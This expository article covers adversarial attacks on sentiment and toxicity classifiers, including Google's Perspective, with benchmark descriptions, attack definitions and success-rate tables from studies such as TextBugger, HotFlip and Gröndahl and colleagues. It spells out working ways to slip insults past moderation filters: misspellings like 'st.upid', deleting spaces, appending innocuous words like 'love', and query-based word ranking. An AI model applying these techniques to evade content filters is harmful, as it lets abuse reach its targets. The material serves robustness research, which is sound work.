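# Adversarial attacks on sentiment and toxicity classifiers

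## The task, the benchmarks and what counts as a successful attack

A sentiment classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing, usually a review, a label such as "positive" or "negative". A toxicity classifier labels online comments as "toxic" or "non-toxic". Shops, film sites and forums use these programs because they receive far more text than their staff can read. An adversarial attack rewrites a text so that the program's label changes but a human reader still sees the original opinion or insult. The rewritten text is called an adversarial example, and the program under attack is called the target classifier.

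Spammers were rewording their messages to get past filters in the early 2000s. Researchers later began attacking sentiment and toxicity classifiers, and the attacks soon became easy enough to run in bulk. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) used off-the-shelf software to collect 1.5 million successful attacks for *TCAB*.

### From text to score to label

A typical classifier first splits the text into words or pieces of words and turns each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic, with weights that the developers fitted to thousands of labelled examples, then combine the vectors into one raw number z for each class. A last step, the softmax, converts the raw numbers into confidence scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

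p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the raw numbers for a review are 2.0 for "negative" and 0.5 for "positive", the confidence scores are about 0.82 and 0.18, and the label is "negative" because that class has the higher score. Commercial services often give customers these scores. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes one called ParallelDots, whose sentiment tool returned separate confidence values for positive, neutral and negative.

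A site that acts on the label alone treats a score of 0.51 the same as a score of 0.99, so an attacker only needs to push a hostile review's score slightly past the classifier's threshold.

A toxicity score predicts whether annotators would judge a comment toxic, not how nasty the comment is. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) trained classifiers to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions and explained how the score's meaning depends on the training labels. If the labels are fractions (0.7 when seven of ten annotators saw an attack), the score predicts the share of annotators who would see one. If the labels are majority verdicts, the score is the probability that most annotators would see one. A mild insult that everybody recognises should therefore score higher than a vicious one that half the readers miss.

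### Who wants the label changed

The simplest motive for an attack is to avoid moderation. The commenter wants the insult to reach its target without the filter catching it, and an adversarial example does this.

Li and colleagues point out that recommendation systems classify user reviews and use the results to rank films and products, so someone could gain from a wrong label. But anyone who only wants to raise a film's ranking can write a positive review. An attack is useful only when the system has to classify a review differently from how human readers understand it, for example when a rival posts apparent praise that the system counts as a complaint.

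Testers look for faults before somebody else finds them, and they produce most published attacks. Unlike attackers, they want to know about errors in every direction, including ones that nobody would pay to cause.

### The benchmarks

Researchers mostly test on the same few collections of labelled text. The average lengths below for IMDB and MR come from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). The other lengths come from Asthana and colleagues, who give a slightly higher average for IMDB, 231 words.

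| Dataset | Labelled texts | Average words | Source of the label | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 50,000 film reviews | 215 | The reviewer's star rating | Half positive |
| MR (Rotten Tomatoes) | 10,662 snippets | 20 | The verdict of the full review | Half positive |
| SST-2 | 67,349 training, 872 development, 1,821 test | 19 | Paid readers | 44.2% / 55.8% in training |
| Wikipedia toxicity | 159,686 comments | 68 | Human raters | 9.6% toxic |
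| Civil Comments | 1,804,874 comments | 51 | Human raters | 8% toxic |

Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, built the IMDB set because they distrusted its predecessor, a benchmark of 2,000 reviews. About half of the reviews in each of that benchmark's test portions shared a film and a label with a review in the training data, so a classifier could do well by memorising the names of characters. IMDB has at most 30 reviews of any film and uses different films for training and testing. Reviews with 4 stars or fewer out of 10 count as negative and those with 7 or more as positive, and the set leaves out those in between. IMDB is therefore a fairly easy test, because the reviewers all had strong opinions and a reader should rarely have trouble telling whether a review is positive or negative.

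MR is much less clear-cut. Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, downloaded short extracts from Rotten Tomatoes, usually a sentence each, and gave every extract the label of the review it came from. According to their notes, which Hugging Face's *Movie Review Data* page reproduces, they assumed that an extract from a "fresh" review was positive and one from a "rotten" review negative. Nobody checked the sentences one by one. Yet a hostile review can contain a kind sentence, and Pang and Lee themselves mention reviews that list many good points before they get to the fatal flaw. (The same page also carries a script for converting the data which, as printed, writes out the positive extracts twice, once under each label. Anyone who trained on the result would have a classifier that needs no attacking.)

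The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST, took the MR sentences and replaced their inherited labels with readers' judgements. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) split 11,855 sentences into 215,154 phrases and had three people rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. The readers rated many whole sentences close to neutral, although every sentence had come with a firm positive or negative label. Wang and colleagues (2018) included SST-2, the two-class version, in *GLUE*, a widely used suite of language tests. The sizes in the table come from *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023). SST-2's training set has more than five times as many items as the treebank has sentences, so most of the items must be sentence fragments. GLUE's organisers keep the test labels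 hidden, which makes attacks harder to measure.

For toxicity, the early public data came from Wulczyn and colleagues, two of whom worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit. They drew 37,611 comments at random from Wikipedia's discussion pages, but most annotators saw a personal attack in only 0.9% of them, far too few to train on. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of the block. This raised the share of attacks to 11.7% of the combined 115,737 comments. At least ten crowd workers labelled each comment. Their agreement was 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is in line with other studies of online abuse but not very high. The Wikipedia toxicity data in the table is a related but separate set, with labels for toxicity in general.

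Class balance affects how impressive an accuracy figure is. Asthana and colleagues trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on several of these datasets. It correctly labelled 96.5% of the Wikipedia test comments and 87.0% of the IMDB reviews. But a program that always answers "non-toxic" would be right about 90% of the time on data with Wikipedia's balance, while guessing on IMDB would be right 50% of the time.

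The IMDB figure also depends on how much of each review the classifier reads. Asthana and colleagues gave their IMDB classifiers at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) per review, which cut off roughly half of an average review. Jin and colleagues report 92.2% for BERT on the same benchmark, and the cut-off probably explains part of the gap. It also limits the attacker, because edits beyond the cut-off have no effect.

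### The definition, and the part nobody can compute

Write x for the original text, x′ for the rewrite, F(x) for the label that the target classifier gives, and y(x) for the true label, meaning the one that human readers would give. The rewrite x′ is an adversarial example if

1. F(x′) ≠ F(x), so the classifier's label has changed;
2. Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, where Sim is some measure of similarity and ε a threshold that the researcher picks;
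3. y(x′) = y(x), so the true label has not changed.

The third condition is label preservation. Jin and colleagues include only the first two conditions in their formula and describe the third in words as a property that good adversarial examples should have. Li and colleagues do much the same, but define success as any label other than the true one. The two definitions agree when the classifier's original label is correct. When that label is wrong and there are only two classes, changing it corrects the mistake, so researchers normally count only attacks on texts that the classifier first labels correctly.

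Label preservation is essential to a successful attack, but the attacker's software cannot check it. A program that could predict how human readers would judge any rewritten review would be a perfect sentiment classifier. A second classifier can estimate the label, but it also makes mistakes. Some researchers pay people to judge the finished rewrites, but an attack may try hundreds of candidates for a single text, too many for people to read.

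So the software relies on proxies. The most common is a semantic similarity score. A separate model, often Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A score near 1 means that the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Other common constraints limit each replacement to words whose vectors are close to the original word's, or to words with the same part of speech. Attacks that misspell words usually limit the number of letters they change. Some attacks also reject a rewrite if a language model assigns it too low a probability.

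All of these can pass a rewrite that reverses the opinion. Word vectors are learned largely from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts, as in "the worst film of the year" and "the best film of the year". Maas and colleagues found in 2011 that vectors learned from context alone put "wonderful" near "amazing" but did not capture that both are the opposite of "terrible". Li and colleagues had the same problem with "worst" and "better".

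Asthana and colleagues give an example from SST-2, "the acting is amateurish", which the classifier labels negative with 63.7% confidence. One attack misspells the last word as "amateirish", and the label changes to positive, at 82.1%. This is a proper adversarial example, because any reader can see what the word should be. Another attack replaces the word with "enthusiastic", and the label again changes to positive, at 62.3%, but this time the classifier is right, because the new sentence is praise. The software recorded both attacks as successes. When crowd workers checked a sample of the collection, they found that only about half of the sentiment rewrites had kept their label.

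The label y(x) is also not always definite. On IMDB the original label is the reviewer's own rating, while the label of the rewrite can only come from readers, so comparing the two mixes different kinds of judgement. On MR the original sentence may never have conveyed its official label. If readers find an attacked MR sentence neutral, they might have found the original neutral too, so a careful study has to ask them about both. Toxicity labels can rest on a narrow majority. Suppose six of ten annotators call a comment a personal attack, and only five do after a small edit. The majority is gone, but one changed vote is well within the range of ordinary disagreement, so it is weak evidence that the edit removed the insult.

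### Attacks and honest rewrites

Detoxification rewrites toxic comments to make them civil, and sentiment transfer rewrites negative reviews as positive ones. Both change the classifier's label and try to keep the rest of the text intact, so they meet the first two conditions for a successful attack and differ from an attack only in the third.

Deleting "you fool" from the invented comment "Your edit is wrong, you fool" removes the insult, so "non-toxic" becomes the correct label. Changing "fool" to "f0ol" keeps the insult, so "non-toxic" is an error. A program that searches for small edits that lower the toxicity score might produce either one, and the score alone does not distinguish them. A researcher who overlooks this will count correct classifications as successful attacks.

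The cases in between are harder to judge. "Your edit is wrong, silly" is milder than the original but still a bit rude. It counts as an attack only if most readers would still call it toxic, and finding that out requires asking them.

### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. If F_y(x) is the confidence score for the correct class y, the derivative ∂F_y(x)/∂x_i shows how strongly that score depends on the i-th word. Li and colleagues use this derivative to decide which words to alter first. A classifier's developers can attack it this way, and so can anyone else if its parameters are public.

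In a score-based attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the labels and confidence scores. Instead of using gradients, which are unavailable, the attacker can delete one word at a time, resubmit the text and measure how far the score drops. Suppose the invented sentence "the plot is a dreary mess" scores 0.95 for "negative". The score falls to 0.70 without "dreary" but only to 0.94 without "plot", so the attacker starts with "dreary".

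In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's label, not its score. This makes the attack much harder, because an edit that lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.55 returns the same label as an edit that does nothing. One way to handle this is to start with a heavily altered text that already gets the wrong label, then restore the original words one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong.

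The papers use inconsistent terms for how much access the attacker has. Jin and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who receives confidence scores, while Li and colleagues use it whether the attacker receives scores or only a prediction. Asthana and colleagues add a "gray-box" category for attacks that assume some information about the target. Access to scores matters a great deal, so it is worth checking for each attack.

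Every text the attacker submits is a query, and queries cost money or count toward a limit. Ranking a text's words by deletion takes one query per word plus one for the original, or 21 for an average MR snippet and 216 for an average IMDB review. Asthana and colleagues allowed 500 queries per text, so on IMDB the ranking alone could use more than two-fifths of them before the attack tried any replacements. They also found that several attacks of this type failed on texts of more than 1,000 words, and the limit is probably part of the reason.

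An attacker who cannot query the target can only build adversarial examples against another classifier and hope that they also fool the target. When they do, researchers call it transfer.

### Counting successes

Suppose a researcher takes 100 reviews and the classifier labels 90 of them correctly. Its clean accuracy is 90%. She attacks those 90, and for 81 of them the attack finds a rewrite that changes the label. The classifier still labels 9 of the 100 correctly, so the after-attack accuracy is 9%. The attack success rate is 81 out of 90, which is 90%. In general,

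success rate = (clean accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / clean accuracy

The same experiment can be reported as 9% accuracy under attack or as a 90% attack success rate, so it matters which figure a paper gives. The success rate also depends on the classifier's accuracy before the attack, which in this case was 90%. If a classifier with a clean accuracy of 60% also fell to 9%, the success rate would be 85%, because the remaining 9% is a larger share of the original accuracy.

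Suppose human readers judge that 40 of the 81 rewrites changed the opinion. Only 41 are then adversarial examples in the full sense, so the success rate falls from 90% to about 46% and the after-attack accuracy rises from 9% to 49%. These new figures may slightly understate the attack's strength, because it might have found a better rewrite if someone had rejected the bad one. Even so, a success rate reported without a human check could be off by a factor of two.

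The perturbation rate is the share of a text's words that the attack changes, averaged over many texts. Changing three words in a 20-word MR snippet gives a rate of 15%, while changing ten words in a 215-word IMDB review gives just under 5%. Low rates are therefore easier to achieve on long texts. Even at a low rate, a reader may well notice ten odd words in a review, and one well-chosen word can reverse the meaning of a sentence of any length. Average similarity scores have the same weakness, because the unchanged text in a long review keeps the score high.

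### Two directions in one figure

On a balanced sentiment benchmark, half of the attacks make criticism look like praise and the other half do the reverse. Researchers commonly pool the results. Jin and colleagues, for instance, report one after-attack accuracy for each pairing of classifier and dataset. That suits a tester, but a real attacker usually wants only one kind of change, and the pooled figure may be a poor guide to how often that kind succeeds. In the example above, if the 90 correctly labelled reviews were 45 negative and 45 positive, a 90% success rate could mean that the attack worked on all 45 negative reviews and 36 of the positive ones, or the reverse.

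Pooling both directions of attack would distort the results more with toxicity data, because more than nine in ten of the Wikipedia comments are harmless and most of the attacks would try to make harmless comments look toxic. Asthana and colleagues therefore pooled both directions for sentiment but attacked only the toxic comments in their abuse datasets. They could think of one use for making harmless text look toxic, which is to trick someone else into posting it and getting banned, but they expected this to be much less common than evading the filter.

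## Misspelled insults and added words against Google's Perspective

Perspective is a toxicity classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit opened to the public in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The service was free and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day, some of them from the *New York Times*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers started attacking it within weeks of its launch and continued as Jigsaw changed the model, so their results cover several versions.

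### Nine comments from a demonstration page

The Perspective website had a box where anyone could type a comment and see its toxicity score, along with sample comments about climate change, Brexit and the US election. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered the rude words in nine of these samples by hand on 24 February 2017. They doubled a letter, swapped two letters, put a full stop inside the word or put spaces between all its letters. The score of a comment ending "you're an idiot" fell from 84% to 20% when "idiot" became "idiiot". "They're stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts" fell from 86% to 2% when "stupid" became "st.upid". Across all nine comments, the average score fell from about 85% to about 14%.

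This was a score-based attack. Not every misspelling worked, so the researchers needed Perspective's scores to find the ones that did. Perspective gave most random or misspelled words a score of 34%, and Hosseini and colleagues describe it as somewhat robust to random changes in toxic words. But a misspelling that worked in one comment was likely to work in others, so an attacker could build a list and stop experimenting.

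The researchers also tried adding "not" to the same comments. "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%, against 89% for the original, and all nine negated versions scored between 65% and 84%. So Perspective reacted strongly to the word "stupid" and hardly at all to the negation. That would explain both results, because a classifier that relies on a few rude words has little other evidence of toxicity when someone misspells them.

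These examples don't give an attack success rate, because Hosseini and colleagues picked the nine comments and chose the alterations to show a variety of errors, and they don't report how many attempts failed. They also didn't ask readers whether the altered comments were still insulting, although readers would almost certainly understand "idiiot".

The researchers suggested some defences, mostly with reservations. A spell-checker could correct the words first, but it might cause more false alarms. Adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from correctly labelled adversarial examples, would help with the misspellings in the training data, but nobody can list every variant of every word. A site could also temporarily block users whose comments keep failing the filter, which would slow the search for a misspelling that works.

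### Unknown words and diluted insults

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, ran automated versions of such attacks on whole test sets. They rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from four earlier papers. Two used short runs of characters as features and were trained on the Wikipedia personal-attack comments of Wulczyn and colleagues. The other five used words and were trained on tweets.

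The researchers altered only the hateful texts, in three ways. They changed words by swapping two inner letters or replacing letters with digits. They changed word boundaries by inserting a space inside words or deleting all the spaces. They also kept the original text and added between 10 and 50 innocuous words at the end.

They measured the damage with the F1 score for the hateful class. If P is the share of flagged texts that really are hateful and R is the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that catches no hateful texts. The table shows results for four of the seven classifiers. The LSTM and the CNN+GRU are two kinds of neural network.

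| Classifier | Unaltered | Letters swapped | Digits for letters | Spaces added | Spaces deleted | Common words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| LSTM on words | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| CNN+GRU on words | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression on words | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

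The word-based classifiers did so badly because they have a fixed vocabulary of words that were common enough in the training data. They replace every other word with the same placeholder, the unknown token. "Idiiot" and "st.upid" therefore become the same token as a rare place name, and the classifier can't use what it learned about "idiot". Deleting all the spaces turns the entire comment into one unknown word. The label then depends only on which class the unknown token was associated with in training, which for these classifiers was evidently the harmless one.

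The same mechanism can make a classifier look better than it is. Gröndahl and colleagues tested whether the classifiers could tell hate speech from tweets that were offensive but not hateful. One correctly put 89% of the offensive tweets in the non-hateful class, while the others did no better than chance. But this classifier had a tiny vocabulary. On average, more than 40% of the words in each tweet were unknown to it, and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text.

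Character-based classifiers are less affected by misspellings. The word "idiot" contains the three-character runs "idi", "dio" and "iot", and "idiiot" still contains two of them. Adding a space inside words had no effect on these classifiers. Deleting the spaces between words did hurt their performance, probably because runs that include a space mark where words begin and end.

Added words work differently, and they hurt both kinds of classifier. Suppose a simple classifier gives each word a number for how toxic it is, averages the numbers to get z, and computes the toxicity score as 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). In a five-word comment with one insult worth 5 and four neutral words worth 0, z is 1 and the score is 0.73. Adding 20 friendly words worth −0.3 each lowers the total to −1 over 25 words, so z is −0.04 and the score is 0.49, which changes the label even though the insult is still there. Real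 classifiers combine their evidence in more complicated ways, but harmless material can still offset hateful material. Gröndahl and colleagues describe this as a difference between prevalence and presence. A comment is hateful if it contains anything hateful, whereas a classifier's output depends on which class the text resembles overall.

They suggest bringing back keyword methods, which respond to the presence of a hateful word and ignore the rest. This would stop the dilution, but it could also flag harmless sentences. In their own tests of Perspective, adding a common swear word to "You are great" raised the score from 0.03 to 0.82. They therefore also recommend trying methods that ignore swear words that appear singly, but it isn't clear how a keyword system could do this and still respond to a single hateful word. A keyword list would also miss misspellings.

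Adversarial training worked fairly well against most of the attacks. For example, it raised the LSTM's score from 0.27 to 0.68 on comments with added common words. It did not help word-based classifiers when the spaces were removed, because each comment becomes a new "word" that will probably never occur again. Developers of character-based classifiers can easily counter that attack by deleting the spaces from all texts, in training and in use. This lowered F1 by at most three points.

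Gröndahl and colleagues then combined the two strongest attacks, deleting all the spaces and adding the word "love". F1 fell to 0.01 or less for the five word-based classifiers but stayed at 0.52 and 0.55 for the two character-based ones. The researchers also tried the combined attack on Perspective, using the nine comments from the 2017 paper, and rescored the old misspellings. Five of the nine comments are in the table.

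| Altered word | 2017: before → after (Hosseini and colleagues) | 2018: before → after, same change (Gröndahl and colleagues) | 2018: no spaces, plus "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 0.84 → 0.20 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.35 |
| st.upid | 0.86 → 0.02 | 0.92 → 0.38 | 0.37 |
| stuipd | 0.89 → 0.17 | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.35 |
| mo.ron | 0.80 → 0.13 | 0.96 → 0.64 | 0.35 |
| s c r e w | 0.79 → 0.17 | 0.90 → 0.78 | 0.35 |

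Jigsaw had evidently changed the model in between, and most of the 2017 misspellings no longer lowered the scores much. But the new attack brought all nine comments below 0.40, Perspective's upper limit for "unlikely to be considered toxic". Eight of the nine scored either 0.35 or 0.37 despite differing considerably in length and wording, as one would expect if the run-together text had become a single unknown word and the score reflected little else.

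Gröndahl and colleagues did not test how readers respond to the altered comments. They admit that deleting the spaces makes a comment noticeably harder to read, and they assume that readers will see where the added words begin. This is plausible for one "love" at the end but less so for 50 random words, which might make the comment look like spam.

### An attack that learned from another attack

In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) misled Perspective without using its scores to choose their changes to the text. They first trained their own toxicity classifier on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments released by Alphabet, Google's parent company. They could then run HotFlip, a white-box attack, on this classifier.

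HotFlip looks for the single character whose replacement would do the most damage. Let L be the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label. HotFlip estimates the effect of replacing character a at position i with character b as

∂L/∂x_i^b − ∂L/∂x_i^a

and searches for the replacements with the largest values. It repeats this until the label changes, which is slow because every step requires more runs of the classifier.

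Gil and colleagues ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments and recorded the position and new character of every replacement it made. They then trained a second neural network to predict these replacements from the text alone, in effect teaching it which letters in a toxic comment matter most to a classifier. The trained network needs no gradients, and it was 19 to 39 times faster than the versions of HotFlip that needed a similar number of changes.

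In the test on Perspective, the fastest version of the generator altered each of 136 toxic comments until the researchers' own classifier scored it below 0.5. This took an average of five character changes per comment. Perspective's average score for the comments fell from 0.90 to 0.67 after the changes. About 57 of them (42%) lost the "toxic" label, which means that the attack on the researchers' classifier transferred to Perspective in those cases.

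Gil and colleagues counted scores above 0.7 as toxic, below 0.3 as non-toxic and anything in between as uncertain. Their 42% includes comments that only became uncertain, and a site that hides everything above 0.5 would have caught some of those. But nobody adjusted the comments to Perspective, and an attacker who could see its scores would probably have done better, as Li and colleagues' *TEXTBUGGER* did.

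Five annotators in this study judged 150 sentences, some toxic, some harmless and some attacked, and no annotator saw both versions of the same toxic sentence. They called 89.8% of the toxic originals toxic and 87.6% of the attacked ones, so the attack preserved the label almost every time. These sentences came from a different version of the generator than the one used on Perspective. That version needed more changes per comment (8.6 against 5.05 on the researchers' own classifier), so if anything its output should have been harder to read. Some of the attacked sentences do take a moment to read. For example, "This article sucks" became "This article xuxks", and its score fell from 0.93 to 0.22.

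### A classifier without a vocabulary

To handle unknown words, Jigsaw built a model that has no list of words. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which uses Charformer, a design that reads text as raw bytes, one per letter in English. The model therefore receives "idiiot" as six letters, five of which spell "idiot", and not as an unknown token.

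Single letters carry little meaning, so the model has to group them, and it learns how to do this in training. At each position it considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and turns each block into a vector. A small scoring network rates the blocks, and a softmax turns the ratings into weights. The vector for position i is then the weighted sum

X̂_i = Σ_b P_(b,i) X_(b,i)

where X_(b,i) is the vector for the block of size b and P_(b,i) is its weight. Finally the model averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence and keeps the later layers fast. In an ordinary system, the developers fix the word pieces before training, and a misspelling can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Here the grouping is part of what the model learns, and it can shift with further training.

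To test the new model, Lees and colleagues took the Civil Comments data and randomly replaced letters with lookalikes, such as "4" or "@" for "a". They also replaced some vowels with asterisks or deleted them. They raised the share of replaced letters from 0 to 50% in steps of ten points and compared the new model with three others: the existing Perspective model, a version of BERT trained on comments in many languages, and a small version of Google's mT5. They measured AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. All four models did about equally well on clean text. As the share of replaced letters rose, all of them got worse, but the new model stayed ahead at every step. After extra training on comments with 30% of their letters altered, the new model returned to its original AUC of 86.0%, while mT5 recovered to 84.5%, 2.1 points below where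 it had started.

This is good evidence that reading characters helps against clumsy or random disguises, but weaker evidence that it helps against attackers. Lees and colleagues replaced letters without checking how the model responded, and random misspellings had already been much less effective than chosen ones in 2017. They say that the test isn't a realistic sample of attacks. AUC also measures only whether toxic comments rank above harmless ones. If an alteration lowers all the toxic scores by the same amount, toxic comments may still rank higher even though many fall below a site's fixed threshold. The test didn't include added words, which had been the most damaging attack on the character-based classifiers of 2018.

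Jigsaw launched the new model on 9 December 2021 for ten new languages. The languages Perspective already served, including English, stayed on their old models at first. Jigsaw later described Charformer on its website as the model used in Perspective.

### Insults with nothing to misspell

Correcting spelling doesn't help a classifier detect a polite sentence that is meant to hurt. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) introduces SASS, a collection of 250 short English texts written to test such cases. Eight of its ten categories, including sarcasm, blackmail and sexual harassment, contain toxic texts without obviously toxic words. Perspective gave "Boys are better at math than girls, it's just a fact" a toxicity score of 24.6%. The ninth category contains harmless sentences that sound rude, and the tenth contains neutral ones.

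With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective flagged 34 of the 250 texts, but only about nine of those were among the 181 that the researchers considered toxic, giving it an F1 score of 0.08. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020 with no special training for the task, reached 0.61 when its prompt included a few examples. Perspective also labelled all 18 of the harmless texts with swear words as toxic, the same weakness Gröndahl and colleagues had found with "You are great".

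The F1 of 0.08 comes mostly from how the researchers built the collection, as they acknowledge. For each category, they wrote 15 sentences that Perspective scored below 0.5, discarding any that scored higher, then wrote 10 more without checking. The eight toxic categories therefore included 120 sentences that Perspective was certain to miss. On 1,000 tweets from an existing hate-speech benchmark, which were not selected this way, the gap between Perspective and GPT-3 almost disappeared, with scores of 0.48 and 0.52.

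The labels are also doubtful, because the three researchers who wrote the sentences also supplied the "human" ratings. Perspective scored "You shouldn't think that way", one of their examples of gaslighting, at 11.3%, and many readers would agree with that score. Piedras and colleagues might accept this, since their complaint is that Perspective follows the majority of annotators and overlooks what a minority finds hurtful. They suggest that their case would be stronger if most annotators rated the SASS sentences as non-toxic. But then the dispute is about the correct label, and a classifier trained on majority labels is working as intended when it gives these sentences low scores. The sentences are also not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they are not rewrites of an original text whose label must be preserved. The swear-word result is more convincing, because Perspective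 scored "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave" at 67.2% and few people would call that sentence toxic.

### The closure, and results that nobody can repeat

Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

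Old results were already hard to repeat, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. It had an online group for announcing changes but said it couldn't announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. The published scores dated from before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts with Perspective in February 2023, the number of openings rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (They call this a 49% drop, but their counts give 46%.) The average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

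Changes to Perspective also affected comparisons between language models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place in the ranking for least toxic text, only because Perspective now gave the same text lower toxicity scores.

Updates to Perspective can distort research on attacks. If someone takes the original scores from an old paper and sends only the rewritten comments to Perspective, part of any drop will come from the update, and the attack will look stronger than it is. An update can also have the opposite effect, as when the score for "idiiot" rose from 0.20 to 0.94. The only safe comparison is to score both versions of a comment at the same time, as Hosseini, Gröndahl and their colleagues did, and to report the date. Even then, the result applies to one version of the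 model, and outsiders cannot tell when that version went out of use.

Different thresholds also make the results hard to compare. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers mostly picked their own thresholds and often didn't report them. Gil and colleagues count a comment as no longer toxic if it scores below 0.7, and Piedras and colleagues if it scores below 0.5, while Gröndahl and colleagues aimed for less than 0.40. A rewrite that scores 0.6 would therefore count as a success only in the first study.

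Hartmann and colleagues have published an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. It shows how Perspective rated existing comments, but testing a new misspelling or other attack after December would require the model itself. They have asked Jigsaw to release the versions for each language, along with the instructions it gave to annotators. They also point out that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, so the long list of criticisms doesn't show that it was worse than its closed competitors. Switching to one of those competitors wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, is available under a name that always refers to the latest model, so OpenAI can change the model without changing the name.

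## TextBugger on movie reviews and toxic comments

Jigsaw's critics attacked only toxicity and hate-speech classifiers, so their results don't show whether sentiment classifiers are easier to mislead. In 2018 Li and colleagues ran one attack, TextBugger, on both kinds of classifier. They used two movie-review datasets, IMDB and MR, and Wikipedia comments from a Kaggle machine-learning competition. Human raters had marked six kinds of toxicity in the comments, including insults and threats, and the researchers merged these into one "toxic" class. They kept 12,630 toxic comments and the same number of non-toxic ones, none longer than 200 words.

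### How the attack chooses its edits

TextBugger has a white-box version, which ranks words by their gradients, and a score-based version for online services. The score-based version first splits the text into sentences and submits each one separately. It drops any sentence whose label differs from that of the whole text and sorts the rest by confidence, highest first. Much of a negative review may describe the plot, and this step finds the sentences that contain the complaint.

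The attack then takes the top sentence and deletes each word in turn. The importance of word j, in a sentence of m words, is the confidence that the classifier loses without it:

C_j = F_y(w_1, …, w_m) − F_y(w_1, …, w_(j−1), w_(j+1), …, w_m)

Starting with the most important word, the attack tries five kinds of change.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Insert a space (short words only) | awful → aw ful |
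| Delete an inner letter | foolish → folish |
| Swap two neighbouring inner letters | foolish → fooilsh |
| Replace a letter with a lookalike or a neighbour on the keyboard | foolish → fo0lish |
| Replace the word with one of its five nearest neighbours among word vectors | foolish → silly |

It submits all five versions and keeps the one that most lowers the confidence in the correct label. If the semantic similarity score has fallen to 0.8 or below, the attack on that text ends in failure. If the label has changed, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise it moves on to the next word and, after the last word, to the next sentence.

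Ranking sentences before words reduces the number of queries. Suppose a review has ten sentences of 20 words each. Ranking the sentences takes 10 queries, ranking the words of the top sentence takes 20, and each altered word takes 5, so an attack that changes three words in that sentence needs about 45 queries. Deleting every word of the review in turn would take about 200 queries before the first edit.

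The researchers compared TextBugger with DeepWordBug, an attack that Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues had introduced earlier that year in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018). DeepWordBug can score a word by replacing it with the unknown token, or by comparing the classifier's output just before and just after it processes the word. It then misspells the top-ranked words until it reaches a fixed limit on edits, without checking whether the label has already changed. With at most 30 edits per text, it reduced a word-based neural network's accuracy on Amazon product reviews from 95.5% to 36.2%. Misspelling randomly chosen words reduced accuracy only to 93.9%.

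### Success rates on the two tasks

The table shows attack success rates for seven of the providers that Li and colleagues tested. DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words in every text.

| Provider | TextBugger, IMDB | TextBugger, MR | TextBugger, toxic comments | DeepWordBug, IMDB | DeepWordBug, toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100% | 95.7% | – | 68.1% | – |
| Microsoft | 100% | 96.8% | – | 56.3% | – |
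| Google | 70.1% | 86.9% | 60.1% (Perspective) | 43.6% | 33.5% |
| IBM | 97.1% | 98.8% | 61.8% | 34.5% | 9.1% |
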